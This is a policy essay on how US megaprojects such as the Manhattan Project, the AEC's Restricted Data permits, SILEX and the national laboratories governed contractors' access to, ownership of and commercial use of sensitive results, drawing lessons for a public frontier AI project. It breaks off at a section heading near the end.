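# How publicly funded megaprojects have governed private contractors' access to sensitive results, and what would suit a public frontier AI project

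## What a contractor may see, own, pass on and sell

A publicly funded megaproject is a research or engineering programme so large, risky or slow to pay off that governments carry most of the cost. Examples include the Human Genome Project, the Manhattan Project (which produced the first atomic bombs) and ITER (a fusion reactor that an international partnership is building in southern France). Governments rarely have the staff and facilities to do such work alone, so they rely on contractors, meaning private firms or other outside bodies that work for the project under any kind of legal agreement. A public frontier AI project, a government programme to build leading-edge AI models, would depend heavily on contractors because private companies train today's strongest models.

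The government picks a firm because the firm already knows how to do the work. The firm then learns more at public expense, and when the project ends, its engineers take the designs, the methods and their knowledge of what failed back to work for other customers. Some of this spread is welcome, because it is how public research reaches industry, but some is not. Yet a firm that expects to lose its own secrets, or to earn nothing from what it helps to make, may stay away or withhold its best technology.

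A project's results are everything it produces that people can know, copy or use, including data, designs, software, inventions, test findings and, in AI, model weights (the numbers set by training that let whoever holds a copy run the model). Results can be sensitive because they matter to national security, have commercial value or could be dangerous if misused. The government wants to keep a missile guidance method from foreign states but may be willing to let a vetted domestic firm hold it for decades. The owner of a cheaper way to make a chip wants to keep it from rivals, but the government that paid for it may want those rivals to have it. A technique for making a virus more contagious could be misused by a compatriot as much as by a foreign army. One result can be sensitive for all three reasons. For example, an AI model that finds flaws in software would be useful to a spy agency,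 profitable to sell and harmful in the hands of a criminal. US law has established rules for secrecy and property but no general legal category for danger as such, so officials mostly rely on those rules to deal with it.

To understand how a project has handled sensitive results, we can ask who may see a result, who owns it, who may transfer it abroad, and who may build a business on it.

Different legal tools govern access, ownership, transfer abroad and business use. Access depends on security clearances, which are government decisions to trust a person or site with classified information, and on confidentiality agreements, which courts can enforce. Ownership depends on patents, trade secrets and data rights. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention, generally for 20 years from filing, in exchange for publishing it. A trade secret has value only while its owner keeps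 it secret. Data rights are the government's contractual rights to use and disclose technical data and software. Export controls govern transfer abroad. Business use depends on conflict-of-interest rules and on licences, which may limit the holder to one field of use, such as medical imaging. Because these rules apply separately, a firm can own an invention outright and still break the law by showing it to one of its own engineers.

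### Background and generated IP

Suppose a public project hires a firm to build a radiation sensor. The firm uses its own patented light-sensitive film, which it has sold for ten years, designs a new readout chip entirely at government expense, and writes calibration software whose cost it shares with the government. The film patent and the unpublished recipe for the film are background IP, intellectual property that the contractor owned before the project or developed outside it. The chip design and the software are generated IP, produced in the course of the project. European contracts call generated IP "foreground".

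Contractors normally keep their background IP and license only what the project needs, while the public has some claim on whatever the project generates. An invention that predates the contract can still fall under the public's claim. US patent law gives the government rights in a "subject invention". *Information on Draft Guidance to Assert Government Rights Based on Price* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, defines this as an invention that a contractor conceived "or first actually reduced to practice" in federally funded work. Suppose the sensor firm had also patented a cooling method years ago but never built it. If it builds the first working version under the contract, the method becomes a subject invention, because filing a patent application does not count as actual reduction to practice. A careful firm therefore builds a working prototype at its own expense before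 it signs the contract.

### Inventions under the Bayh-Dole Act

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities, other non-profits and small firms keep the patents on inventions made with federal money, with the aim of getting those inventions into commercial use. Presidential policy soon extended much the same treatment to large firms. The owner may develop the invention or license it to others, and must disclose the federal support in the patent.

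In return, the government gets a free, irrevocable government-use licence, which lets it use the invention or have others use it on its behalf. In the example, an agency could hire a competitor to make the readout chip for government sensors. The licence does not cover the film. A separate statute lets the government use any US patent without permission, but the owner can then claim compensation in court.

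The government also keeps a march-in right, which lets it require the owner to license the invention to others, or grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. GAO lists four grounds: the owner is not taking effective steps to bring the invention into practical use; a health or safety need is unmet; the owner fails to satisfy public-use requirements in federal regulations; or a licensee breaks, or never gave, a required promise to manufacture in the United States. Agencies have received about a dozen march-in petitions since 1980, most over the price of drugs or other medical technologies, and have rejected them all. One concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient up to $178,000 a year. The health department rejected it in 2023, saying that the drug was widely available and that the proceedings would take too long given the remaining life of the patents.

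Whether a high price alone can justify marching in is still unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, proposed in 2021 to rule out march-in based exclusively on a contractor's pricing decisions, but dropped the provision from its 2023 rule (Congressional Research Service, *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act*). Its draft guidance of December 2023 instead made price a factor. About 91 per cent of the 51,762 comments GAO analysed were in favour, mostly out of concern about drug prices. All 52 universities' comments were against, and many of the universities argued that companies and investors would avoid inventions whose returns an agency might later cut. No agency has ever marched in, so no one can test that argument. As of December 2025, NIST had no date for finishing the guidance.

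The current administration has shown interest in using the power for reasons largely unrelated to medicine. In August 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick moved to use it against Harvard's patents, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). As of February 2026, however, GAO had found no case in which the power had been fully exercised. Others want to go further and manage federal research like a government venture fund. *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026) calls that proposal "a profoundly bad idea".

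March-in is poorly suited to sensitive results because it can only widen access, by adding licensees, and it works only on patents. It doesn't help an agency that worries a firm will sell something dangerous, and if a firm keeps its method as a trade secret, the agency has no patent to license. The exception for "exceptional circumstances" is more relevant. It lets an agency write into the funding agreement that the contractor will not keep title, if the agency determines that this would better serve the Act's purposes. But the agency has to foresee the problem before work starts, which is hard in research. Separate exceptions cover intelligence work and certain weapons and naval reactor facilities that contractors run for the Department of Energy under management and operating (M and O) contracts.

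### Data and software

Much of what a rival would need to copy the sensor is in drawings, process notes and code, and the government's rights to these depend mainly on who paid for their development. Since 1 February 2026, defence contracting officers have applied DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27* (2026), which stands until the department rescinds it or moves it into the permanent regulations. It sets three standard levels of government rights.

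Unlimited rights apply when the government paid for all the development. The government may then use and disclose the material for any purpose and let anyone else do so. Government purpose rights apply when funding was mixed. The government may use the material internally without restriction and may pass it to outsiders for government work, including competitive purchasing, but not for commercial use. Limited rights apply when the contractor paid for all the development. The government may use the data internally, but without the contractor's permission it may not use them for manufacturing and may disclose them outside government only in a few cases, such as emergency repair. The equivalent for privately funded software is restricted rights, which allow the government to run a program on only one computer at a time.

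Officials are supposed to trace the money to the lowest practicable level, down to a component or a single software routine, so one product can carry several sets of rights:

| Part of the sensor | Who paid | Status | Government's rights in the data or software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and its recipe | The firm | Background IP | Limited |
| Readout chip | The government | Generated IP | Unlimited |
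| Calibration software | Both | Generated IP | Government purpose, for a nominal five years, then unlimited |
| Test data the contract calls for | Either | Generated IP | Unlimited, even for tests on the film |

The firm must declare before the award which data and software it will deliver with restrictions. Civil agencies have a similar requirement, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes how bidders list the data they would supply on less than unlimited terms. Permanent wording may take a while. In June 2026 the council in charge of federal purchasing rules proposed new versions of many parts of the code, but Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) does not cover Part 27, on patents and data.

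The defence definition of software includes source code, algorithms and formulae but excludes databases. Model weights are not listed, so a contract for a model should ideally specify their status. Data rights restrict the government far more than the firm. DoD says the contractor "retains all rights" that it has not granted, so unlimited rights let an agency publish the chip design without stopping the firm from selling it.

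### Transfers abroad

Export controls restrict the firm regardless of who owns the result. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles and services. Violations can bring heavy penalties. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports in a case involving a Chinese military university trading under an alias, and faced $140 million in penalties and forfeitures, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026).

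US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If a chip engineer in Ohio is a Chinese citizen without US permanent residence, her employer may need a licence to let her read a controlled design. That depends on the technology, her nationality and affiliation, and the intended use, according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). Training her or working alongside her can also count as a release.

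Most university science is exempt from these controls because it counts as fundamental research. The policy basis for the exemption is National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985. A National Academy of Sciences panel had found that the Soviet Union was acquiring a significant amount of American technology, but that open university research contributed little to the loss. The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. It said the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the funding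 agency was to classify the work, preferably before making the award. Agencies were to leave unclassified work unrestricted unless a statute provided otherwise. One such statute covers Restricted Data, the nuclear information that is secret no matter who produces it.

The EAR implement this policy by requiring no licence for technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. This holds even if no journal accepts the paper, as BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirms. Once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep a result restricted or proprietary, however, BIS treats it as subject to the EAR if it otherwise falls within their scope. If a project decides halfway through to withhold its results, some of its staff may then need permission to go on working. The exemption also does not cover controlled technology that someone gives the researchers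 as an input. If the sensor firm lends a university its film recipe, and the recipe is on the control list, the foreign students in the laboratory may need licences to read it even though they plan to publish all their own findings. The ITAR have long had a narrower exemption, for research at accredited US universities.

NSDD-189 is still in force, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in memoranda of 2008 and 2010, but Mayer Brown sees pressure to narrow it, chiefly over collaboration with China. By contrast, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reported plans in October and November 2026 to ease defence export controls under the ITAR. The EAR's treatment of AI has just changed. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, but the Commerce Department never enforced it and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026,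 in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) notes that the November rule also removed the export classification for model weights. The November rule tightened controls on the chips that train the models.

### Business use and departing staff

By default, a contractor may build a business on what it makes for the government. It owns its inventions, keeps most rights in its data and may sell to any customer export law allows. Under the Bayh-Dole Act, anyone who takes an exclusive licence to use or sell a federally funded invention in the United States must agree to manufacture the products substantially there, unless the agency waives the requirement. An agency can negotiate tighter or looser terms in a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA)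 with a federal laboratory, or in an "other transaction", a flexible agreement that GAO notes may fall outside the Act.

Conflict-of-interest rules have a narrower aim, which is to prevent a firm from using its privileged view of the project against its competitors. Under the defence rules, a support contractor that helps officials oversee a programme may see other firms' limited-rights data only if it has no affiliation with the main contractor, its first-tier subcontractors or their direct competitors. A company must accept restrictions on use and disclosure before it receives government-purpose data. It may then use the sensor firm's calibration code to compete for a government order, but during the protected period it may not put the code into a product for hospitals.

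These terms cover documents and code, but are much harder to apply to what people remember. An engineer who leaves to found a spin-off company that exploits a project's results is still bound by confidentiality agreements, trade secret law and export control, but nobody routinely checks what she does next. Congress considered such a check for the 2026 defence authorisation act. A draft amendment would have required universities with Pentagon-funded research on dual-use controlled items to track the researchers after they left, and to report any later work with listed foreign entities to the Commerce Department. The researchers would also have had to keep reporting. According to Mayer Brown, the final act did not include the amendment.

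## The atomic programme and permits to see Restricted Data

The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, that made plutonium for the Manhattan Project. Under its contract, the government covered its costs, protected it against liability and paid it a fee of one dollar. DuPont's managers did not want to profit from the bomb, because critics had called the company a "merchant of death" for its earnings in the First World War. Any patents from the work went to the government, and when DuPont left Hanford in 1946, it owned none of what it had learned there.

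Other contractors worked under one of two patent clauses written by the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency that ran atomic research before the army took over. Under the "long form", a contractor could keep its inventions and gave the government a free licence, much as firms do today under the Bayh-Dole Act. Under the "short form", the government decided who would own each invention. Vannevar Bush, who directed OSRD, wanted the short form for atomic work so that no company would hold the key patents after the war. In August 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, announced that everyone on the project, in industry and science, had to assign "their entire rights to any invention in this field" to their government.

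The government also filed patent applications in secret. An application records who invented something and when, so a secret one could defeat a rival's later claim without the publication that normally follows. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, traces 25 such applications from 1944 to 1946. The Patent Office gave them serial numbers but did not keep the papers, which stayed in sealed packages with OSRD and later with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1979 officials opened the packages, judged that all 25 applications still contained secrets, and abandoned them because the law no longer allowed patents on atomic weapons.

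Access was controlled as tightly as ownership. Quist, in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, gives the army's two rules. A person had to need information for the job, and could have only as much of it as the job required. For the first time, such controls covered many employees of private companies and universities. Civilian science administrators had introduced this system before the army, which usually gets the credit or blame for it. They wanted to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. Quist notes that the system caused at least one significant delay to the project.

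### Restricted Data

After the war Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have freed "basic scientific" information and restricted only "related technical" information. His committee could not find a workable line between the two, and news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada made it more cautious. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the whole field under a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and created the legal category of Restricted Data.

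The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced it, defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Other national security information becomes secret when an official decides to classify it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it until an official decides to release it. It is therefore often called "born secret" or "born classified".

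The definition covers "all data", without mentioning who produced or paid for the data. The AEC therefore took it to include discoveries a firm made with its own money. Its staff wrote in 1964 that the term covered information from a person who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity". On this reading, a company that invents an enrichment method in its own laboratory, without ever seeing a government document, may break the law by describing it to a customer. However, Energy Department officials told the House Committee on Government Operations in 1980 that the law did not forbid merely possessing Restricted Data. Nor could the department make private researchers submit their work for review.

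The law also limited ownership of inventions, though less so after 1954. The 1946 Act had barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for atomic weapons. The 1954 Act kept the bar only for weapons. An invention with both weapon and civilian uses could now be patented, but the patent gave its owner no rights over the weapon use. Inventors had to either report any discovery useful in atomic energy or file a patent application, which the government would see. The AEC could also declare a patent "affected with the public interest" and license it to other firms at a reasonable royalty. That power went further than today's march-in right because it also covered inventions made without public money.

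In 1970 the physicist Keith Brueckner applied for a patent on fuel pellets for laser fusion, in which lasers compress and heat a pellet until its atoms fuse. The government treated the application as Restricted Data and kept it until 1974 under a secrecy order, which bars publication and delays the patent. The Patent Office then refused the patent because it judged the pellets useful only in an atomic weapon. In June 1980 an appeal court, with the Energy Department supporting Brueckner, reversed that decision because the pellets plainly had other uses.

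### The access permit

Until the mid-1950s a firm could see Restricted Data mainly by working for the government. Reactor builders and electricity companies wanted more access, and President Eisenhower wanted a civilian nuclear industry. The 1954 Act made declassification somewhat easier. Previously the AEC could release data only if this would not "adversely" affect national security, but now it had to avoid only "undue risk". In April 1955 the AEC also began issuing access permits, which let firms without government contracts see specified kinds of Restricted Data for their own business.

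The Energy Department still runs the scheme, under *Permits for Access to Restricted Data*, Part 725 of the energy regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations. On the application form, a company must name its directors and their citizenship, disclose any foreign control and explain what it would do with the data. The applicant must be a US citizen or an American organisation, and cannot be controlled from certain listed countries. For data classified Confidential, the lower level, it usually has to show only a potential use. For Secret data, it must show that it needs the data for particular projects. Some subjects have stricter tests. A firm that wants data on uranium enrichment must have the technical, managerial and financial capacity to enrich uranium, manufacture the equipment on a large scale or use centrifuges in its business, and must be free of foreign ownership, control or influence.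 Firms that provide such a company with substantial professional services can also qualify.

A permit covers the company, but each employee who will read the data also needs a personal clearance. The department reviews the company's plans for guarding documents, then tells the company where to find the data it may see. The permitted categories include reactor fuel and engineering, isotope separation, production rates and costs at the government's plutonium plants, and reactors for rockets and spacecraft. Permit holders cannot see Top Secret data or anything on the design, manufacture or use of weapons.

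Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits* subpart, the department waives its rights in inventions that result from access under a permit. Firms would otherwise have little reason to read government secrets, since the government could claim whatever they went on to invent. In exchange for the waiver, the holder gives up any claim for damages if the government later puts a secrecy order on one of those inventions, and must get the same promise in writing from every individual who will see the data. The holder must also obey security and export rules and pay for clearances, copies and advice. The department does not guarantee that the data are accurate or that using them will not infringe someone else's patent.

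Isotope separation is the exception, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The permit holder must license its patents and unpatented know-how to the government at a reasonable royalty, and to other firms, even foreign ones, if the department asks. It must also report its findings every quarter, open its equipment to inspection, and pay $25,000 for detailed data unless it only provides services to another permit holder. It needs permission to share Restricted Data, even data it developed itself, with anyone the department has not cleared. If it also does enrichment work for the department, it must keep that work separate from its work under the permit, as the department directs. These terms apply "irrespective of whether access to DOE's restricted data information is desired", a phrase that dates from a 1960 dispute over centrifuges.

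Permits normally last two years and are not transferable. The department can revoke one for false statements or broken rules, or whenever it finds this necessary for national security or the public interest.

### What firms did with their permits

Demand grew quickly. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) published these figures about a year after the scheme began:

| | 31 December 1955 | 30 June 1956 |
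|---|---|---|
| Permits in effect | 602 | 912 |
| Requests for limited ("L") clearances | 2,109 | 4,244 |
| Requests for full ("Q") clearances | 632 | 2,533 |
| Confidential reports bought | 2,188 | 11,329 |
| Secret reports bought | 437 | 1,984 |
| Classified visits to AEC sites | 838 | 1,351 |

All the rows except the first are running totals. By the middle of 1958 there were 1,417 permits in effect.

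Electricity companies and their associates held 160 of the 912 permits, and makers of metal products held 151. Consultants held 128, more than twice as many as six months earlier. Permit holders also included 48 insurance organisations and 21 banks and investment companies, since anyone asked to insure or finance a reactor had to judge a technology whose details were largely secret. Permit holders' most common purpose was to manufacture components such as fuel elements, instruments and pumps. The AEC also told permit holders, but not the public, what it would pay for plutonium made in private reactors.

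The AEC was also reducing the amount of information it kept secret. In the first half of 1956, its staff reviewed more than 30,000 technical reports, found that nearly 11,000 could be released in full, and moved more than 8,000 to a lower classification. Full release helped small firms and universities more than a permit could, because they could read a published report without a clearance, a locked cabinet or a stated business purpose.

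### Whether the early contractors kept their lead

General Electric and Westinghouse had a long head start on these newcomers. General Electric took over Hanford from DuPont and ran a reactor laboratory for the government. Westinghouse ran another, where it developed the reactor for the first nuclear submarine. Both had operating contracts of the kind that US national laboratories still use. In 1957 the engineering professor Lawrence Parsegian complained to Congress that "only these favored few" could know the state of reactor technology and were expected to have new ideas about it.

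Both companies used that experience to build commercial reactor businesses. In May 1956 General Electric received permission to build a test reactor in California, planning to use it first to work out details of a large power station for Commonwealth Edison of Chicago. Westinghouse supplied the reactor for Shippingport in Pennsylvania, the country's first large nuclear power station. General Electric's boiling water reactor and Westinghouse's pressurised water reactor became the two standard types in the United States, and the two companies sold most of the reactors there.

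It is less clear that secret information gave them this lead. DuPont knew as much about large reactors as anyone in 1946 but never went into the business of selling them. Ten years later, hundreds of permit holders could read the AEC's reactor reports, but very few became reactor suppliers. Babcock & Wilcox, a boiler maker, did enter the market, supplying the reactor for one of the first two large private power stations to receive a construction permit. General Electric and Westinghouse had teams that had spent years building reactors at public expense. The permit scheme gave other companies access to the reports, but it came too late and offered too little to give them the same experience.

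### Private centrifuge research

The permit scheme was based on the assumption that secrets would pass from the government to firms. In 1960 several American companies proposed to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that spins uranium gas at high speed to separate uranium-235, the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent work on centrifuges. If centrifuges became cheap, a country could make bomb material in a small plant that was easy to hide. But the AEC did not want to shut American firms out of a market that Europeans were entering.

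The AEC first tried to bring the companies into the permit scheme. A firm would get the AEC's centrifuge data and in return would share its own data and license its inventions. The staff realised that a firm that did not want the AEC's data would not need a permit and would escape these conditions. In April 1961 the AEC therefore applied the terms to any firm in the field, whether or not it wanted government data. Several companies had questioned the need for classification and the AEC's claim to their technical data. The agency never said explicitly that their research would be Restricted Data from the moment it was produced, but the rule made sense only if it was.

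By 1964 the AEC's own contractors were far ahead of the private firms, and its staff proposed cutting off private access to government centrifuge data. *Declassification Proceeds Methodically at Energy Department* (Aftergood 2012) reports that the enrichment capacity of US centrifuges rose about 77-fold between 1961 and 1967, from 0.39 to 30 separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. In the second half of the decade, the AEC asked four companies with permits for centrifuge research to stop, and all four did (Quist).

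The companies very probably bore the loss themselves. Franklin Parks, an AEC lawyer, concluded in 1965 that the government "would not be financially liable" if its rules on private data interfered with property rights. The House Committee on Government Operations found no provision in the Atomic Energy Act for compensating inventors for the classification of their inventions as Restricted Data. A Patent Compensation Board could make awards on other grounds, but it had considered only 40 applications by 1980. Two of them included claims over secrecy orders. The board rejected one, and the other ended in a $120,000 settlement that also gave the government the invention.

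The AEC's contractors, meanwhile, carried on with public money. A private firm had taken the commercial risk, and the government then reserved the field for the companies it was paying. The government had a respectable reason, since each additional centrifuge company could leak designs. Still, investors who saw this would have learned not to put money into enrichment without a government contract.

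The AEC also tried to write a general rule, Part 26, for privately produced Restricted Data. It worked on drafts from 1964 to 1969 but never adopted the rule, because lawyers inside and outside government doubted that the agency had the power. When KMS Industries, a Michigan company, approached the agency in 1969 about laser fusion research with possible uses in weapon design, the agency returned to the no-cost contract, which it had used before. The company received no money but accepted the government's security terms, so the government could rely on the company's consent instead of a disputed reading of the Act.

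### SILEX

An Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers in 1992, called Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation (SILEX). In 1996 it sold the rights to evaluate and further develop the process to USEC, an American company that had taken over the US government's enrichment business. In June 2001 the Energy Department announced in the Federal Register that certain elements of the process were Restricted Data, although private companies had produced them.

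Since 1998, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary has been able to classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The department adopted that rule after public interest groups attacked the idea of privately generated Restricted Data, according to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter on government secrecy. SILEX was the first case under the rule, and FAS's *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* called it "the rarest of birds in U.S. classification policy". The head of the department's classification office recalled at least one other private case, involving a similar laser technology, which led Secrecy News to correct an earlier report that SILEX was unique.

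The owners did not contest the decision, and a department official called the process "non-adversarial". They had less to lose than the centrifuge firms, because they could go on developing SILEX under security controls. They could no longer publish those parts of the technology, or show them to partners and customers without clearance. That was probably tolerable for a technology with very few possible buyers, all of whom would need a nuclear licence anyway.

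Commercial success has been slower to come. In September 2012 a General Electric and Hitachi venture won a licence for a SILEX plant in North Carolina, over the objections of arms control groups, but did not build it. Plans then moved to Paducah, Kentucky, where Power Magazine reported hopes of starting in the early 2020s, but the project missed that target. The United States had classified SILEX because it might help someone make a bomb, and the technology's foreign origin also limited how the government could use it. The developer confirmed in 2014 that the government could not use material from the proposed Paducah plant for national security purposes, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2014). USEC, by then a competitor, was presenting itself as the only firm able to meet the government's national security needs.

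### The argument over "born secret"

The argument for secrecy from birth is about timing. An official can classify a document only after learning that it exists, and by then its author may have published it. If a single discovery could let another country build a bomb, even a short delay in classifying it might matter. In 1980 the Energy Department told Congress that the concept was as vital "in an era of nuclear proliferation and terrorism" as it had been after the war.

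Early secrecy did once make a large difference, although no law required it. In 1940 American physicists agreed among themselves to hold back papers on nuclear fission. One withheld paper showed that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. The American result might have corrected their mistake. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading American names had vanished from the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

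Critics objected first to the effect on research. The lawyer Oscar Ruebhausen told Congress in 1953 that atomic data should be "born free", with exceptions for weapons and for whatever the AEC could show to be dangerous. In 1956 an expert panel recommended that Congress limit Restricted Data to weapons. The patent lawyer Theodore Kenyon said in 1957 that outsiders dared to publish only what they knew was stale, because almost nobody outside the declassification office was sure what was still secret. The AEC replied that it had already removed whole subjects from the category, and that new findings in those subjects were unrestricted from the start.

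A separate dispute was whether Congress had meant to cover private ideas. The Attorney General thought in 1947 that it had, but suggested amending the Act to remove doubt, which Congress never did. In 1965 Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, argued that Congress would surely have mentioned such a drastic power if it had intended one. Parks replied for the AEC that the 1946 Act could be understood only in light of the public's determination to protect the secret of the bomb. The New York City Bar Association pointed out in 1967 that important private research had begun only after the 1954 Act, so Congress had never faced the question. It called the AEC's reading "fragile support" for such a limit on individual rights. Barrett and the bar association seem to have the stronger argument. A definition that says "all data" can include private data, but it is weak evidence that Congress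 considered private data.

The bar association also argued that the AEC's proposed rule would violate the First Amendment and deprive people of liberty and property without due process. A court came close to settling the free speech question in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without access to classified documents, had worked out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works and written an article about it for the Wisconsin magazine *The Progressive*. The government asked a federal judge to stop publication. The magazine replied that the information was already public and that the Act was too broad and too vague to restrict the press. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. While the appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter in which another amateur set out substantially the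 same information, and the government dropped its case. The magazine was left with legal expenses of about $250,000.

No higher court ruled on the injunction, so the power to silence a private citizen with no connection to the government remains largely untested. The House Committee on Government Operations postponed judgment on the Act because court papers had not reached it in time, but its report still criticises a patchwork of laws that let the Energy Department suppress or claim "virtually all the intellectual property its eye can see". Representative Paul McCloskey suggested at the hearings that the threat of prosecution was having more effect than the law itself, and the department's lawyer conceded that this "may very well be true".

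That would explain why the concept has worked much better on companies than on individuals. The four centrifuge firms and the owners of SILEX all complied without a court order. A firm that wants to build an enrichment plant will need licences, clearances and probably government customers for decades, so it has a strong reason to avoid a dispute with the government, whereas Morland needed nothing from the Energy Department. This difference matters for proposals to treat AI research as born secret, because much of that research comes from people who could publish it immediately and have no licence to lose.

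## The US national laboratories since 1980

The Hanford arrangement, in which a company ran a government-owned plant, became the usual way to run American nuclear research. The Department of Energy, which took over the AEC's work, has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The government supplies the site, the equipment and nearly all the money. A company, university or non-profit, known as the operator, employs the staff and runs the laboratory under an M and O contract, which generally lasts five years and can be renewed.

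Until 1980 the laboratories worked mainly for the government. Congress has since told them to help American industry too. An operator therefore helps decide which outside firms get the laboratory's inventions, and sees some of those firms' secrets.

### What the operator earns

In 1949 the AEC wanted an industrial firm to run Sandia, the New Mexico laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. It turned to AT&T, the telephone company, which was strong in research and manufacturing. According to Sandia Lab News (2019), AT&T's president, Leroy Wilson, was worried about a pending government antitrust suit against the company and preferred to take no profit and no fee. A subsidiary of AT&T's manufacturing arm took over that November, and the government paid only its expenses until AT&T gave up the contract in 1993.

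Later operators have taken a fee. Lockheed Martin's was $15.9 million in fiscal 1999, on a budget of $1.5 billion, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Lockheed Martin and DOE agree to new Sandia National Labs operations contract*. The present operator, a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell, works under the Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NA0003525* (2023), which runs to April 2027. For fiscal 2021 the department offered a fixed fee of $21.4 million and up to $8.6 million more for good performance. The operator earned $28.8 million of this, on a budget of $2.84 billion from the department. It also had a fixed fee of $10.1 million for about $1.13 billion of work for other sponsors. In both years the operator's fees came to about 1 per cent of the laboratory's total funding.

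The Department of Energy can cut an operator's fee for mishandling secrets. Under the standard management and operating clauses in its *Subpart 970.52*, a lapse that risks the loss of Top Secret information costs the operator 26 to 100 per cent of the fee for the period. The cut is 11 to 26 per cent for a lapse involving Secret information and up to 11 per cent for Confidential information. The clause also covers the fixed fee, which partly answers an industry official who complained, when Lockheed ran Sandia, that with a high fixed fee "you're going to get the money no matter how you perform" (Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol 18 No 20*). But the clause cannot take more than the fee, so even a disastrous leak would cost the operator about 1 per cent of a year's spending. The department can also have individuals removed, up to the operator's most senior manager, which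 may worry the people in charge more.

### What the operator may see and use

The operator's staff do the laboratory's work, so they see almost everything their clearances allow. That includes designs and test data from outside firms, some of which may compete with the operator's parent. A rival of Honeywell that sends a component to Sandia for testing needs some assurance that Honeywell's product engineers will not read the results.

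Sandia's operator must be a separate company with no other business. It must sign a confidentiality agreement with each firm that gives it proprietary information, and get a written promise from every employee who will see that information. It also files conflict-of-interest disclosures every year. Laboratory staff may not help the operator or its parent bid for similar commercial work until they have been off the laboratory contract for a period that the Department of Energy sets. The operator needs the department's approval to license a laboratory invention to one of its own affiliates, and it may not take on outside work that would make it compete directly with private American firms.

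The Department of Energy's *Subpart 970.27*, on patents and data, gives the government ownership of data first produced under the contract, but lets the operator use the data "for its private purposes", subject to patent, security and other terms. So an operator's parent can still learn from unclassified work that does not contain another firm's secrets.

When the contract ends, the operator hands its successor the government's records and any patents, licences, royalty accounts and company shares that arose at the laboratory. Most of the staff also stay. When AT&T took over Sandia, 1,700 employees of the previous operator, the University of California, moved to AT&T's payroll. A departing operator takes away little besides experience, much as DuPont did when it left Hanford.

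### The duty to commercialise

The Stevenson-Wydler Act of 1980 required federal laboratories to look for commercial uses for their work and to set up offices to do so. The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 let laboratories staffed by government employees sign cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) with outside parties. The National Competitiveness Technology Transfer Act of 1989 extended CRADAs to contractor-run laboratories and required their contracts to make technology transfer part of the laboratories' mission. A later defence act let the plants that make nuclear weapons sign CRADAs too.

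Ownership of a laboratory's inventions depends on who runs the laboratory and what work it does. A non-profit or small-business operator may keep title to its inventions under the Bayh-Dole Act. A large company must assign its inventions to the government unless the Department of Energy grants it a patent waiver. At sites devoted mainly to weapons or naval reactors, the government takes title by default, whoever the operator is.

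The department has also reserved certain fields under the Act's "exceptional circumstances" provision. Even a non-profit operator needs special permission to keep title to inventions in uranium enrichment, nuclear waste storage or classified technology. The standard clause lets the department add fields during the contract without the operator's consent, so it does not have to foresee every sensitive invention at the start.

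An operator that owns an invention must spend the licence income left after patent costs and the inventors' share on research, education and technology transfer at the laboratory, rather than keep it as profit. If net patent income in a year exceeds 5 per cent of the laboratory's budget, 15 per cent of the excess goes to the Treasury.

### Ways in for an outside firm

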